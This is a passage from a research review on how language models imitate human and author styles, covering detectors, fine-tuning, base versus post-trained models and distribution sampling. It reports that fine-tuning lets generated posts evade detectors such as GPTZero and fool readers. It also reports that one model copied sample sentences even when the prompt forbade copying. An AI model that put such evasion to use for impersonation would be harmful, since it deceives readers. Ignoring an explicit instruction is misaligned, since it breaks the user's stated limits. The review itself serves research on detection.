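The replies that were hardest to detect were also further from the real replies in meaning. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and saying what the person would say are competing goals for current models.

Their results for the 20 candidates support a weaker claim, that among replies from the same set-up, passing as human and being close in meaning seem almost unrelated. The candidate most likely to pass as human was also the closest in meaning about 5% to 10% of the time. Picking at random would give 5%, and the overlap should be lower than that if the two goals competed. Choosing the candidate closest in meaning also usually left the detector's accuracy about the same or lowered it a little.

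The measure itself may explain part of the trade-off. Suppose a user would answer a certain post with a joke 60% of the time and with a complaint 40% of the time. A model that always jokes matches the user's kind of reply 60% of the time. A model that jokes and complains in the same proportions as the user matches it only 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time. The second model imitates the user better but scores lower. A second reply from the same user would show how much of the gap is natural variation, but people seldom answer the same post twice.

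Even so, a convincing style is no evidence that the content is right. Wrong content may not matter to someone filling a simulated forum with plausible posts, but it would mislead a researcher who wants to know how particular users would react to a new policy. The researcher can't solve this by choosing the candidate closest in meaning to the real reply, because they don't have that reply.

### Grammar and vocabulary

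Style is easier to study in longer texts. In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart and colleagues (2024) collected academic articles, news, fiction, podcast transcripts, blogs and scripts. They gave six models about the first 500 words of each text and had them write the next 500. Four models were post-trained (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3) and were told to keep the style, tone and diction of the original. The other two, the base versions of the Llama models, simply continued the text. After removing cases where any model had failed, they had 8,290 texts, each with a human continuation and six generated ones.

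The researchers counted 66 features that the linguist Douglas Biber developed for comparing kinds of text. The post-trained models used present participial clauses, such as "leaning on his agility", two to five times as often as people did. They used nominalisations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "destruction") 1.5 to 2 times as often. GPT-4o used passives that don't name who acted about half as often as people did. For all these features, the base models were closer to the human rates.

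The differences in vocabulary were larger still. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini used "camaraderie", "palpable", "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people did, and some obscenities less than a hundredth as often. The base models' word use was much closer to people's. The 70-billion-parameter Llama models had mostly the same habits as the 8-billion-parameter ones, so size made little difference, as in the social media study.

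Base models' text still differed from human writing. All the Llama models started clauses with "and" more often than people did. Base models also tend to get stuck repeating themselves. The smaller base model used the name "Deborah" 52 times as often as people did, largely because it wrote the name 308 times in a single text.

Reinhart and colleagues trained a classifier on the 66 features to identify which of the seven sources had produced a text. It was right 66% of the time, against 14% for random guessing, and most of its mistakes were between two sizes of the same model. It misclassified only 4.2% of the generated texts as human. Even if the two base models produced all of those, they would be only about 13% of the base models' texts. The classifier therefore identified most of the base models' texts as machine-written, even though their average rates for the features were close to human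 ones.

### Register in English and Czech

Register is the variety of language that suits a situation, such as a legal contract or a chat between friends. In *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025) used Biber's method, which groups linguistic features that tend to occur together into a few dimensions. English has six of these dimensions, and a similar analysis of Czech gives eight.

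English texts can be scored on a dimension from informational to involved writing, with more involved texts scoring higher. "I think you'll love it, it's so easy" is involved because it has personal pronouns, a present-tense verb of thinking, contractions and short words. "Ease of use accounts for the popularity of the device" makes a similar point, but it is informational because most of its content is in nouns. If a blog post begins in the involved style and a model continues it in the informational style, the continuation scores lower than the blogger's own writing.

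The researchers gave models the first 500 words of each text and compared the continuation with the real one. Human texts also change register as they go on, so for each dimension d they divided the average difference by a standard error, SE_d, calculated from the differences between the two halves of the human texts:

b_d = (average of human score − model score) / SE_d

The overall score is √(b₁² + b₂² + … + b₆²) for English, and a lower score is better.

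The best model in English was the base version of Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters. Its average shift was about as large as the shift between the first and second halves of the human texts. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well, though it shifted significantly on three of the six dimensions. It did especially well on the dimension that separates explicit references from ones that depend on the situation, such as "over there", where most models failed.

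Most models made texts more informational and references more explicit. The post-trained version of Llama 3.1 failed completely on some texts, giving them all nearly the same extreme scores. GPT-3.5's chat version differed from its text-completion version mainly in fiction, while press and academic texts changed little. (The completion version isn't a true base model, because it had also had reinforcement learning.)

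One of the texts is a memoir in which the writer recalls saying "hope so" as a kind of apology in advance. Llama 3.1 continued it in the same plain, hesitant voice. GPT-4.5 kept the subject but exaggerated the style, writing about "real, deep, soul-sustaining hope" and calling it "brave, grounding, life-giving".

Base models lost their advantage in Czech, where neither Llama 3.1 nor davinci-002 could produce usable text. According to Milička and colleagues, most base models repeated fragments or switched to English. The best model in Czech was Claude 3 Opus, an assistant, but its score of about 40 was almost as bad as the worst scores in English. The Czech score adds up eight dimensions instead of six, but that difference is too small to explain the gap.

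English made up about 93% of GPT-3's training data, and every other language except French and German made up less than 1%, which limits the mixture argument in practice. A researcher who wants to simulate a Czech forum may therefore have to use an assistant model despite its style.

### Fine-tuning on tweets

Fine-tuning an assistant on a community's posts can make its text much harder to detect as machine-written. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) had GPT-4o summarise the topic and stance of each of 11,000 human tweets on controversial subjects such as Brexit and abortion. Four models then wrote tweets from these summaries, before and after fine-tuning on up to 2,000 other tweets.

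The four unmodified models in the study, which it calls "base models", are all chat models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two post-trained versions of Llama. The results therefore show how far fine-tuning can change an assistant, but not that it improves on a true base model.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o's tweets were longer than human ones, contained far more emojis and rarely mentioned other users. Fine-tuning made most of these differences negligible, but the tweets went from having too many hashtags to too few. The table shows how often different judges correctly distinguished GPT-4o's tweets from human ones.

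| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Detector trained on tweets from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, a commercial detector | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Human readers | 61.2% | 53.9% |

Fine-tuning lowered GPTZero's accuracy to chance and left human readers' accuracy only slightly above it. But a detector trained on the fine-tuned model's tweets was still right almost three-quarters of the time.

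Pagan and colleagues found a smaller and less reliable benefit from fine-tuning, but they added it when the prompt already contained samples and related posts, and four of their nine models were true base models. Both studies are consistent with the view that fine-tuning helps mainly by undoing the assistant style.

### Why matching the average isn't enough

Suppose half the posts on a forum have 10 words and the other half have 70, while a model imitating them always writes 40. The model's average length is exactly right, but a detector could use length alone to tell its posts from the real ones every time.

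Matching every feature separately isn't enough either. Suppose half the forum's posts contain both slang and typos, and the other half contain neither. A model that independently adds slang to half its posts and typos to half matches both rates, but half of its posts will have one without the other, which never happens on the real forum. A detector that flags only these posts will catch half the model's posts and flag no human ones, so it will be right 75% of the time on an equal mix of human and model posts.

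No detector could do better in this example. With equal numbers of human and generated texts, the highest possible accuracy depends on the total variation distance between them:

highest accuracy = ½ + ½ × total variation distance

Here the distance is 0.5, which gives 75%. By the same formula, if a detector reaches 75% on new texts, the true distance must be at least 0.5. A poor result proves much less, because a better detector might find differences that this one missed.

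Münker, Schwager and colleagues (2026), in *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset*, fine-tuned Qwen3 8B to write replies on X in English and German, each time showing it three of a user's earlier replies. (Their "base model" is again a model prompted in a chat format.) In English, the cosine similarity between the average grammatical features of the fine-tuned model's replies and those of human replies was 0.98. Even the model without fine-tuning scored 0.94, so large differences look small on this scale.

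The researchers then trained a classifier to sort replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. They report F1 scores, which are high when a classifier finds most texts of a kind and wrongly includes few others. In English, its best average result included F1 scores of 0.65 for human replies and 0.64 for fine-tuned ones. Random guessing among three equally common kinds would score about 0.33. The classifier could therefore partly separate replies whose average grammar was almost the same.

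### Fooling detectors and fooling people

Unlike readers, a detector trained on a model's own output is trained on thousands of labelled examples from that model and can combine many small differences. Its success shows that the generated texts differ systematically from human ones, but not that anyone reading the forum would notice.

People are often much easier to fool. In *The Collective Turing Test*, Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues (2025) showed 203 people pairs of Reddit discussions, one real and one in which a model had written all the comments. Participants mistook the generated discussion for the real one 39% of the time. Guessing would give 50% accuracy, and they chose correctly in 66% of the pairs with GPT-4o but only 56% of those with Llama 3 70B. The length of the discussions had no significant overall effect on accuracy, even though longer ones should provide more evidence.

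The researchers gave the models some help by copying the structure of each real discussion and telling them roughly how long each comment should be. When asked how they had recognized the models' writing, the most successful participants often mentioned polished or formal wording, a lack of typos and slang, and commenters who agreed with each other too much. In Kalashnikova, De Bufala and colleagues (2026), *TURING*, two automated detectors reached 88% accuracy, well above that of human readers.

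A detector that works on one model may also fail on another. In Dawkins and colleagues' study, a detector trained on tweets from the unmodified GPT-4o was right only 50.5% of the time on tweets from the fine-tuned version. In *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in two commercial detectors, which usually rated text from base models as human, but not text from the post-trained versions. But Pagan and colleagues trained detectors that could recognise base models' replies, so the commercial ratings don't show that base models write exactly as people do.

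Fooling people doesn't show this either. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), interrogators had to decide which of two conversation partners was human. They chose GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time when it was prompted to adopt a humanlike persona. They chose Llama 3.1 with the same prompt 56% of the time, and GPT-4o, the baseline, 21% of the time. They would choose a perfect imitation half the time. An interrogator who knew that GPT-4.5 was more convincing than the real people could have picked the less convincing partner and been right 73% of the time.

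## Imitating one writer by prompting and by fine-tuning

To write like a particular person, a model needs information about that person's habits. A user can put samples of the person's writing in the prompt, which leaves the model unchanged, or fine-tune the model on a larger collection, which changes its parameters. Nearly all the recent experiments used assistant models rather than base models.

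### Samples from everyday writers

Much of the earlier research focused on famous authors and politicians, whose writing is plentiful in training data. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested six assistants on 400 less prominent writers: 50 journalists, 150 people from a collection of emails at the energy company Enron, 100 Reddit users and 100 bloggers.

GPT-4.1 summarized each of about 40,000 texts. The assistants then wrote a new text from each summary and five randomly chosen samples of the same person's writing. Four of the assistants also wrote from the summary alone, which shows how much the samples contributed.

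The researchers trained classifiers to identify the most likely authors from each collection, and others to predict whether the generated text and the original had the same author. They also ran GPTZero. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| | News | Email | Reddit | Blogs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target among the five likeliest authors, real text | 95% | 80% | 90% | 96% |
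| The same, five samples | 92% | 60% | 36% | 44% |
| The same, summary only | 88% | 29% | 19% | 20% |
| Same author as the original, five samples | 97% | 96% | 66% | 21% |
| The same, summary only | 94% | 86% | 53% | 10% |
| GPTZero rates it human, five samples | 20% | 54% | 21% | 19% |
| The same, summary only | 0% | 2% | 1% | 1% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that assistants imitate people better in structured formats, such as news and email, than in blogs and forums. The news results support this only weakly. Journalists tend to cover distinct subjects, so the summary alone put the right journalist in the top five 88% of the time, and the samples added only four points. The email results are more convincing, because the samples raised the rate from 29% to 60%, and real emails reached only 80%. The samples also helped on Reddit and blogs, but the imitations still scored far below real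 posts.

Increasing the number of samples from two to ten made very little difference. By the earlier arithmetic, a few hundred words can be enough to identify one writer among a million, so a lack of information is probably not the main obstacle.

The choice of samples mattered more. In a follow-up with three of the models, samples on the same topic as the new text lowered the top-five rate for emails from 69% to 36%. Wang and colleagues suggest that samples on a single topic show less of a writer's range. They also gave the models up to 50 words of the real text's opening to continue, which is close to what a base model does in pre-training. For blogs, adding the opening raised the share that GPTZero rated human from 9% to 22%, though GPTZero was given only the part the model wrote.

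All the models ran at a temperature of 0, which makes results easier to reproduce but also suppresses the less likely word choices that help make a style personal. The study may therefore underestimate how well the same models can imitate a writer at a normal temperature.

### The gap between generated and human text

An assistant's imitations of different people can differ from one another without resembling any of those people. Sawant found this in PersonalBench, a study of 50 bloggers. The assistant Qwen 3 32B wrote 1,000 posts from neutral summaries, with four kinds of information about the target blogger. The table shows the average LUAR similarity between sets of five generated posts and five of the target's real posts.

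| What the model received besides the summary | Similarity to the target |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.484 |
| Five of the blogger's posts | 0.508 |
| A style profile, which the model wrote from up to ten posts | 0.502 |
| The blogger's posts, posts by three others to avoid, and figures such as average sentence length | 0.494 |
| *For comparison: two different bloggers* | 0.626 |
| *For comparison: the same blogger twice* | 0.756 |

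All four methods scored well below two randomly chosen people. The best method beat the control by 0.024, and each score has a margin of error of about 0.02.

When Sawant compared generated posts only with each other, pairs that imitated the same blogger had an average similarity of 0.932, and pairs that imitated different bloggers averaged 0.858. LUAR scored a same-target pair as more similar than a different-target pair 92% of the time. The model therefore varied its writing by target, but within a narrow style of its own.

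Only a little of this variation made the posts more like the target blogger's writing. Generated posts scored 0.497 against their target blogger and 0.459 against other bloggers, a gap of 0.038. In human text, the gap between same-blogger and different-blogger scores is 0.130. Subject matter may account for part of the 0.038, because the average includes the posts the model wrote without any information about the blogger's style.

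Sawant's experiment can't show that the model's style is embedded in its architecture, as Sawant suggests, because it tested only assistants, and a base model has the same architecture as the assistant made from it. A smaller test with GLM-4 32B gave scores of 0.417 to 0.576, also below the figure for two different people. LUAR was trained on human Reddit posts, so its scores for machine text may be less reliable.

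People also find it hard to remove an assistant's style. Baumler and colleagues had participants edit AI drafts until the drafts sounded right. They found that a participant's edited drafts were more similar to other participants' edited drafts than to the participant's own unaided writing.

While preparing the experiment, Sawant also found that including the blogger's own wording in the prompt can make imitation look better than it is. When the prompt included the first sentence of the blogger's real post, a language model acting as judge accepted 50% of the control's posts as the blogger's own. When the prompt used a neutral summary instead, the judge accepted 22%. The control had no other information about the blogger, so the difference came from the blogger's wording in the prompt.

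### Copying as opposed to imitation

Gupta and Ishihara tested six assistants that were current in January 2026 on Amazon reviews. Each model received three reviews by one person, about 2,100 words in all, and wrote a review of a product in a category the samples didn't cover. One prompt gave minimal instructions, while the other listed aspects of style to match, such as sentence rhythm and vocabulary, and forbade copying. An imitation counted as successful if its LUAR distance from the samples was below the same-author threshold of 0.265.

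Gemini 3 Pro succeeded 32.5% of the time, Claude Opus 4.5 2.5% and Grok 4.1 Fast 1.5%. DeepSeek 3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.2 never succeeded. Claude's average distance from its targets was 0.377, about the same as the distance between two different people (0.371).

Gemini's lead came largely from copying. The researchers compared two halves of each reviewer's reviews to find out how often people repeat themselves, and found 58 identical sentences across all 100 reviewers. Gemini's reviews shared 743 sentences with the samples under the simple prompt, and 690 under the prompt that forbade copying. In one sample, the reviewer regretted not thinking of a brand "before I had bought the Proctor-Silex". Gemini reused the sentence and changed only "the Proctor-Silex" to "the off-brand torture device".

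Copied sentences may be enough for a forger who needs one convincing message, but they are useless to a ghostwriter who needs new material.

People have favourite phrases, so a good imitation would repeat a writer's phrases about as often as the writer does. Gupta and Ishihara measured how many three-word sequences two sentences share, on a scale where 1 means the sentences are identical. The highest score within each reviewer's own work averaged 0.33. Gemini's figure was above 0.9, Claude's was between 0.23 and 0.27, and GPT-5.2's was about 0.15. Forbidding copying lowered GPT-5.2 Pro's figure from 0.29 to 0.10, further below the human level.

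Consistent writers were easier to imitate. The more a reviewer's samples differed from each other, the further the imitations were from those samples. The rank correlations were between 0.37 and 0.66 for five of the models, and weaker and statistically uncertain for DeepSeek. Some of this may come from the measure, since a text can be close to all of a writer's samples only if the samples are close to each other. Having an unusual style made no reliable difference. The researchers had selected the 100 most consistent reviewers from a pool of 2,144, so a typical reviewer would probably be harder to imitate than these results suggest.

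A classifier that used only word frequencies also correctly identified a review's source (one of the six models or a person) 87% of the time. "I've", "it's" and "don't" each appear twice among its most useful features, probably because some texts had curly apostrophes and others straight ones, so part of its accuracy may come from typography.

### Fine-tuning on an author's plain text

The simplest way to fine-tune a base model on a writer is to continue its pre-training on that writer's text, with the same cross-entropy loss. In terms of the mixture formula, this gives the writer's habits more weight in every context, so the prompt no longer has to identify the writer. It can also teach the model habits it had not learned.

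Liu, Diddee and Ippolito (2024), in *Customizing Large Language Model Generation Style using Parameter-Efficient Finetuning*, did this with the base version of Llama 2 7B and ten authors whose books are on Project Gutenberg, among them Jane Austen, P. G. Wodehouse and Virginia Woolf. They call the result StyleTunedLM. To keep the cost low, they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes each original weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

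W′ = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. With 8 columns in B and 8 rows in A, training adjusts only 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. Each author can then have a separate set of these small matrices, called an adapter.

Fine-tuning lowered the model's perplexity on other books by the same author by an average of 7%. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so the loss fell by about 0.1 bits per token.

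The researchers then had the models continue short openings for 256 tokens, and used a classifier to decide which of the ten authors each continuation resembled most. The classifier chose the intended author for 88% of the fine-tuned models' texts, compared with 69% of the unmodified base model's texts when its prompt included five excerpts by the author, and 68% when it included ten. Random guessing would choose the intended author 10% of the time.

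The amount of training text made a large difference:

| Tokens by the author | Classifier chooses the intended author |
|---|---|
| 4,000 | 11% |
| 28,000 | 44% |
| 56,000 | 81% |
| 80,000 | 88% |

Each model was trained on its text three times, so a smaller collection also meant fewer updates to the model. The 4,000-token training set had only about 16 excerpts. More passes might have improved that result, at the risk of the model memorising the excerpts.

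Fine-tuning on plain text also weakens a model's ability to follow instructions, because novels contain few of them. Liu and colleagues tried to restore this ability by merging an author's adapter with one trained on instructions. Similarity to Woolf's style rose from 0.57 with the instruction adapter alone to 0.70 with both adapters weighted equally. The models without an instruction adapter averaged 0.95 across the ten authors, but on different prompts.

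### Learning the style without the subject matter

A model fine-tuned on Wodehouse learns about characters such as Jeeves as well as Wodehouse's style. When Liu and colleagues prompted the fine-tuned models to produce names, half of the names in the Wodehouse imitations came from the training text. The researchers then excluded people's names from the loss, so the names remained in the model's input but it was not trained to predict them. The share fell to 23% for Wodehouse, and from 61% to 45% for Austen.

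They consider the effect on style minimal. But accuracy on the Austen imitations fell from 100% to 76%, so the classifier had probably been relying partly on the names. The 88% in the main test may therefore partly reflect subject matter too.

Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *EDITORS Know Your Style! Editing LoRA Subspaces for Stylistic Attribution and Imitation*, try to remove content more generally. They treat the text of author a as a mixture over contents c:

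T_a(t) = ∫ S_a(t | c) dC_a(c)

C_a describes what the author tends to write about, and S_a describes how the author would express given content. Describing a football match in Austen's style requires S_a, but ordinary fine-tuning trains the model on text that combines the two.

Their method, EDITORS, has four steps:

1. A language model rewrites the training passages as neutral statements, which keep the events and claims but lose the author's way of expressing them.
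2. The researchers train a temporary adapter on these statements.
3. They find the k directions in the network's internal activity to which this adapter responds most strongly, and collect them in a matrix V.
4. They discard the temporary adapter and train a new one on the author's real text, with those directions removed from its input.

The last step replaces the activity x with (I − VVᵀ)x, which is x without its components along the k directions. A larger k removes more content. The researchers apply this step only in selected parts of the network, because style and content overlap and the model still needs information about its topic. In the researchers' tests, EDITORS produced text closer to the target's style than the alternatives did, and copied less from the training text.

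Another approach rewards style directly. In *Capturing Classic Authorial Style in Long-Form Story Generation with GRPO Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Bahja and colleagues (2025) trained a judge model to score how similar two texts are in style and used the score as the main reward in reinforcement learning. Their 8-billion-parameter model wrote stories of 1,200 to 1,500 words in the style of one novel each by Twain, Austen, Dickens and Hardy. Its style score averaged 0.893 on a scale from 0 to 1.

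However, the same judge provided both the reward and the final score, so the model could have learned the judge's quirks instead of the authors' styles. In the researchers' test of the judge, pairs of genuine passages from two books by the same author averaged only 0.68. The imitations scored higher, which is a reason for suspicion, although the figures aren't fully comparable because the test covered different authors and a range of lengths.

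### Fine-tuned models against trained writers

The strongest evidence for fine-tuning comes from Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025). *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* compared how well AI assistants and 28 writers imitated 50 celebrated authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. Nearly all the writers came from leading US creative-writing programmes, and each received $75 per passage and had no time limit.

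In the first condition, the writers and three assistants (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) worked from the same prompt. It contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style, and a detailed account of what happens in one real passage. The task was to write that passage in up to 450 words.

In the second condition, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They bought the books, divided them into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, and had GPT-4o describe the content of each excerpt. They then trained each copy to produce the original excerpts from their descriptions, leaving out the passages used in the test.

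The 28 writers also served as expert readers, though they never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. Readers in both groups compared an AI passage with a human imitation without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's real passage and chose the imitation closer to it. To judge quality, they chose the better-written imitation.

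The results are odds ratios, which divide the odds that a reader picks the AI passage by the odds that the reader picks the human one. If readers pick the AI passage 74% of the time, the odds are 0.74/0.26 = 2.85 for the AI passage and 0.26/0.74 = 0.35 for the human one, so the odds ratio is about 8. An odds ratio of 8 therefore means that readers picked the AI passage about three times out of four, not eight times out of nine. The table gives the equivalent percentages in brackets.

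| | Samples in the prompt | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Style, expert readers | 0.16 (29%) | 8.16 (74%) |
| Style, general readers | 1.06 (51%) | 16.65 (80%) |
| Quality, expert readers | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
| Quality, general readers | 1.82 (57%) | 5.42 (70%) |

Experts clearly preferred the human imitations when the assistants had only samples to work from, even though these authors are famous and the prompt was far richer than those given for everyday writers. Fine-tuning reversed the preference. The fine-tuned model beat the human imitators on style more than half the time for 29 of the 30 authors.

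General readers agreed with each other only slightly more than chance, so their percentages are averages over very different tastes. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) analysed the reasons readers gave in a companion study. Lay judges mostly mentioned flow, organisation and clarity, while experts discussed narrative voice, imagery and syntax. The experts' judgements are therefore better evidence about imitation.

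In the companion study, experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before fine-tuning and the AI passage in 62% afterwards. These figures are higher than the percentages in the table, probably because each pair of passages counts once, by majority vote.

Fine-tuning also removed most of the traces that detectors look for. Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones, while GPTZero flagged 91% and 0%. Before fine-tuning, experts tended to reject the passages that Pangram rated most likely to be AI, partly because of their clichés. After fine-tuning, clichés no longer had a measurable role.

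The amount of text by an author had no clear effect on the result. Tony Tulathimutte's model was trained on two books and Haruki Murakami's on 22. This doesn't contradict StyleTunedLM's finding that the amount of text had a large effect, because even the smallest collection here was bigger. The cheapest model cost $25, including $3 to generate 100,000 words. Training cost $25 per million tokens, so the remaining $22 covered about 0.9 million tokens. If that counts three passes over the same books, the books contain about 290,000 tokens, more than three times the largest collection in the StyleTunedLM test.

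The median cost was $81 per author, compared with about $25,000 for a human writer to produce 100,000 words. The $81 doesn't include the work of turning separate passages into a book.

Several features of the experiment favoured the fine-tuned models. They had learned from the author's complete works, while the human writers had 20 excerpts. The researchers also generated a new passage whenever one repeated the author's text word for word or left out required content, and they had GPT-4o correct grammar and inconsistencies. The results come from only 30 passages, one from each model. The two conditions also differ in more than fine-tuning, since the first used three assistants and 50 authors.

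The study shows that a fine-tuned model can imitate a novelist better than a trained writer working from excerpts can. Because the human passages were also imitations, the study doesn't show that readers would mistake the model's work for the novelist's own.

### Novelists and social media users

These results seem to conflict with Pagan and colleagues' social media experiments, where fine-tuning had mixed effects and detectors still caught most of the replies. But the two studies differ in nearly every respect.

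| | Chakrabarty and colleagues | Pagan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Celebrated novelists | Ordinary users |
| Text by each target | At least two books | Short replies |
| Model | GPT-4o | Eight models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and one with 70 billion |
| Task | Up to 450 words, from a detailed account of the content | One-sentence reply, with no account of the content |
| Detector | Ready-made | Trained on each model's own output |

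The detectors probably explain much of the difference. Dawkins and colleagues found that tweets from a fine-tuned GPT-4o evaded GPTZero, but a detector trained on that model's own tweets often identified them. Chakrabarty and colleagues used only ready-made detectors, so one trained on the output of their fine-tuned models might also identify those passages.

The models' starting points matter too. GPT-4o had a strong assistant style for fine-tuning to remove, while the base models in the social media study did not.

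The novelists' passages were longer, which should have made them easier to detect. But a model can also show a narrative voice in 450 words, while a one-sentence reply may contain almost nothing personal except an opinion.

The effect of model size is harder to assess. GPT-4o outperforms small open models at most tasks, but the 70-billion-parameter model in the social media study did no better than the smaller ones. StyleTunedLM also learned recognisable styles with only 7 billion parameters, which suggests that a large collection of text can make up for a small model. Its test was easy, though, because the classifier had to choose between ten authors, one of whom wrote in the eighteenth century.

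Everyday writers seldom have such a collection. Pagan and colleagues based each description of a user on 100 replies. If a reply averages 20 words, that is 2,000 words, compared with 100,000 or more in two novels. Text can also be scarce in more formal writing. *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer* (2026) had only about five abstracts by each researcher, too few to train a separate adapter for each researcher. It trained one adapter on all the authors together and supplied three abstracts by the target author as input.

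A writer's fame may make imitation easier, regardless of how much of their text is used for fine-tuning. GPT-4o's pre-training data probably included these novelists' work, along with reviews and essays about their style, so fine-tuning may have strengthened knowledge the model already had. The writers imitated in the StyleTunedLM study are also well represented in pre-training data, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. To separate the effect of fame from that of the amount of text, researchers could fine-tune the same model on equal amounts of text by a famous novelist and by someone whose diary or letters have never been online.

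### Base and post-trained versions compared

If post-training gives a model a style of its own, its base version should be better at imitating one person from samples of their writing. Controlled evidence for this is scarce. A fair test would compare the base and post-trained versions of the same model on the same writers, with prompts as similar as possible, and check whether the output resembles each target writer's work more than other people's.

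The StyleTunedLM study compared how well a base model and Llama 2's chat version imitated individual authors. A classifier attributed 69% of the base model's texts to the intended author, but only 26% of the chat version's. However, the base model's prompt included five excerpts, while the chat version's prompt had only the author's name and an instruction to write in that style. The difference in results could therefore come from the model, the prompt or both.

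Pagan and colleagues gave base models and assistants the same information about individual users, and their detector had more trouble telling the base models' replies from human ones. It didn't test whether a reply sounded like the right user. One of their two pairs of small models also isn't an exact match, since it compares the first version of Mistral 7B with an assistant made from a later version. The comparisons by Milička and colleagues concern register, which many writers share.

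*Training LLMs with Reinforcement Learning for Intent-Aware Personalized Question Answering* (2026) trained the base and post-trained versions of three models in the same way to tailor answers to a user's needs. The post-trained versions learned faster and ended up about 2% better on average. This suggests that further training can almost eliminate a difference between base and post-trained models, but the study measured how well the answers suited the user, not whether they sounded like the user.

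A blogger recounted that a friend had spent a long time trying to get various models to imitate the blogger's style, and had found that using the base version of a much larger model, Llama 3.1 405B, mattered more than anything else. This account is second-hand and gives no scores, but it is a reason to test the claim experimentally.

The main practical difficulty is giving both models the same task, because a base model doesn't reliably follow instructions. One solution is a prompt that pairs each of five sample posts with a neutral summary and ends with a sixth summary, so that either model can continue the pattern by writing a post. The researchers would then compare the generated posts with new posts by the target writer and by similar writers, and check for copied sentences.

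## What post-training does to the ability to imitate

Even with matched prompts, it is hard to compare how well a base model and its post-trained version imitate a person, because nobody knows exactly how often the person would give each answer. The comparison is easier when the prompt states a distribution in numbers and the model only has to sample from it. This narrow test requires no knowledge of people, but it isolates the ability to give different answers in the right proportions when asked the same question many times, which every simulated survey requires.

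### Drawing from a stated distribution

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, first told the assistant GPT-4o to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. They asked for one answer per call at a temperature of 1, and it answered A in all 200 calls. When they swapped the percentages, it answered B in all 200. The percentages evidently affected its answer, but it responded as if it had been asked for the more likely option. In another test, it was supposed to answer 1 and 5 half the time each and never 2, 3 or 4, but it always answered 1.

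GPT-4o has no public base version, so Jang and colleagues tested three pairs of smaller models. The five target distributions were an even choice among five numbers, a fair coin, a 70/30 split, and two uneven distributions over five options (40/10/0/10/40 and 50/20/10/10/10). The table shows the average total variation distance from the targets, with 200 calls per target.

| | Base | Post-trained |
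|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.20 | 0.54 |

The post-trained version did worse in every pair, but even the base models all did slightly worse on average than a program that ignored the percentages and chose every option equally often. That program would average a distance of 0.18 on these targets. All three base models failed both of the uneven five-option targets, with distances of 0.30 or more. The best evidence that they used the percentages at all comes from the 70/30 split, where an even split would score 0.20. Llama scored 0.15, Qwen 0.08 and Mistral 0.03. Mistral's score is about as close as 200 truly random draws would come.

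At the other extreme, a program that always gave the most likely option would average 0.54, the same as the post-trained Qwen model. The post-trained Llama model was less consistent. It scored 0.02 on the 70/30 split, better than its base version, but 0.41 on the fair coin.

### Error grows with the amount of post-training

The developers of OLMo 2, an earlier family of open models from Ai2, released a copy of the model after each training stage. On the same five targets, the 7-billion-parameter version had these average distances:

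| Stage | Distance from the targets |
|---|---|
| Base model | 0.236 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.321 |
| After DPO | 0.411 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.442 |

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO each increased the error by about 0.09, and reinforcement learning increased it by 0.03. Each stage started from the model produced by the previous one, so these figures don't show what each method would do on its own.

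More training alone doesn't have this effect. Qwen2.5-Coder started from the same base model as the post-trained Qwen model and was then trained on trillions more tokens of non-instruction text. Its distance was 0.168, slightly lower than the base model's 0.203.

The base models in these tests saw three worked examples, while the post-trained models received a plain request in their chat format, so the prompts could explain some of the gap. Another experiment removed that difference. Jang and colleagues subtracted the base model's parameters from the post-trained model's and added a fraction α of the result back to the base model:

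θ(α) = θ_base + α · (θ_tuned − θ_base)

This is the base model at α = 0 and the post-trained model at α = 1. Every version received the same prompt with three examples.

| α | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1 | 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning only | 0.236 | 0.234 | 0.254 | 0.274 | 0.317 | 0.410 |
| Qwen2.5, full post-training | 0.198 | 0.248 | 0.291 | 0.379 | 0.459 | 0.519 |

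In both models, the error rose with the size of the change. With the prompt held fixed, the gap between the base and post-trained Qwen models was 0.26 instead of 0.34, so the prompt accounts for at most about a quarter of the original gap. The last column is weaker evidence than the others, because pushing parameters past their trained values could damage a model in other ways.

All these pairs have 7 or 8 billion parameters. Larger assistants show the same failure, but there are no base versions to compare them with. When Jang and colleagues asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 47 every time. GPT-5.4 did much better, giving 59 different numbers in 200 calls, though a truly random process would give about 87.

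### Why a higher temperature doesn't help

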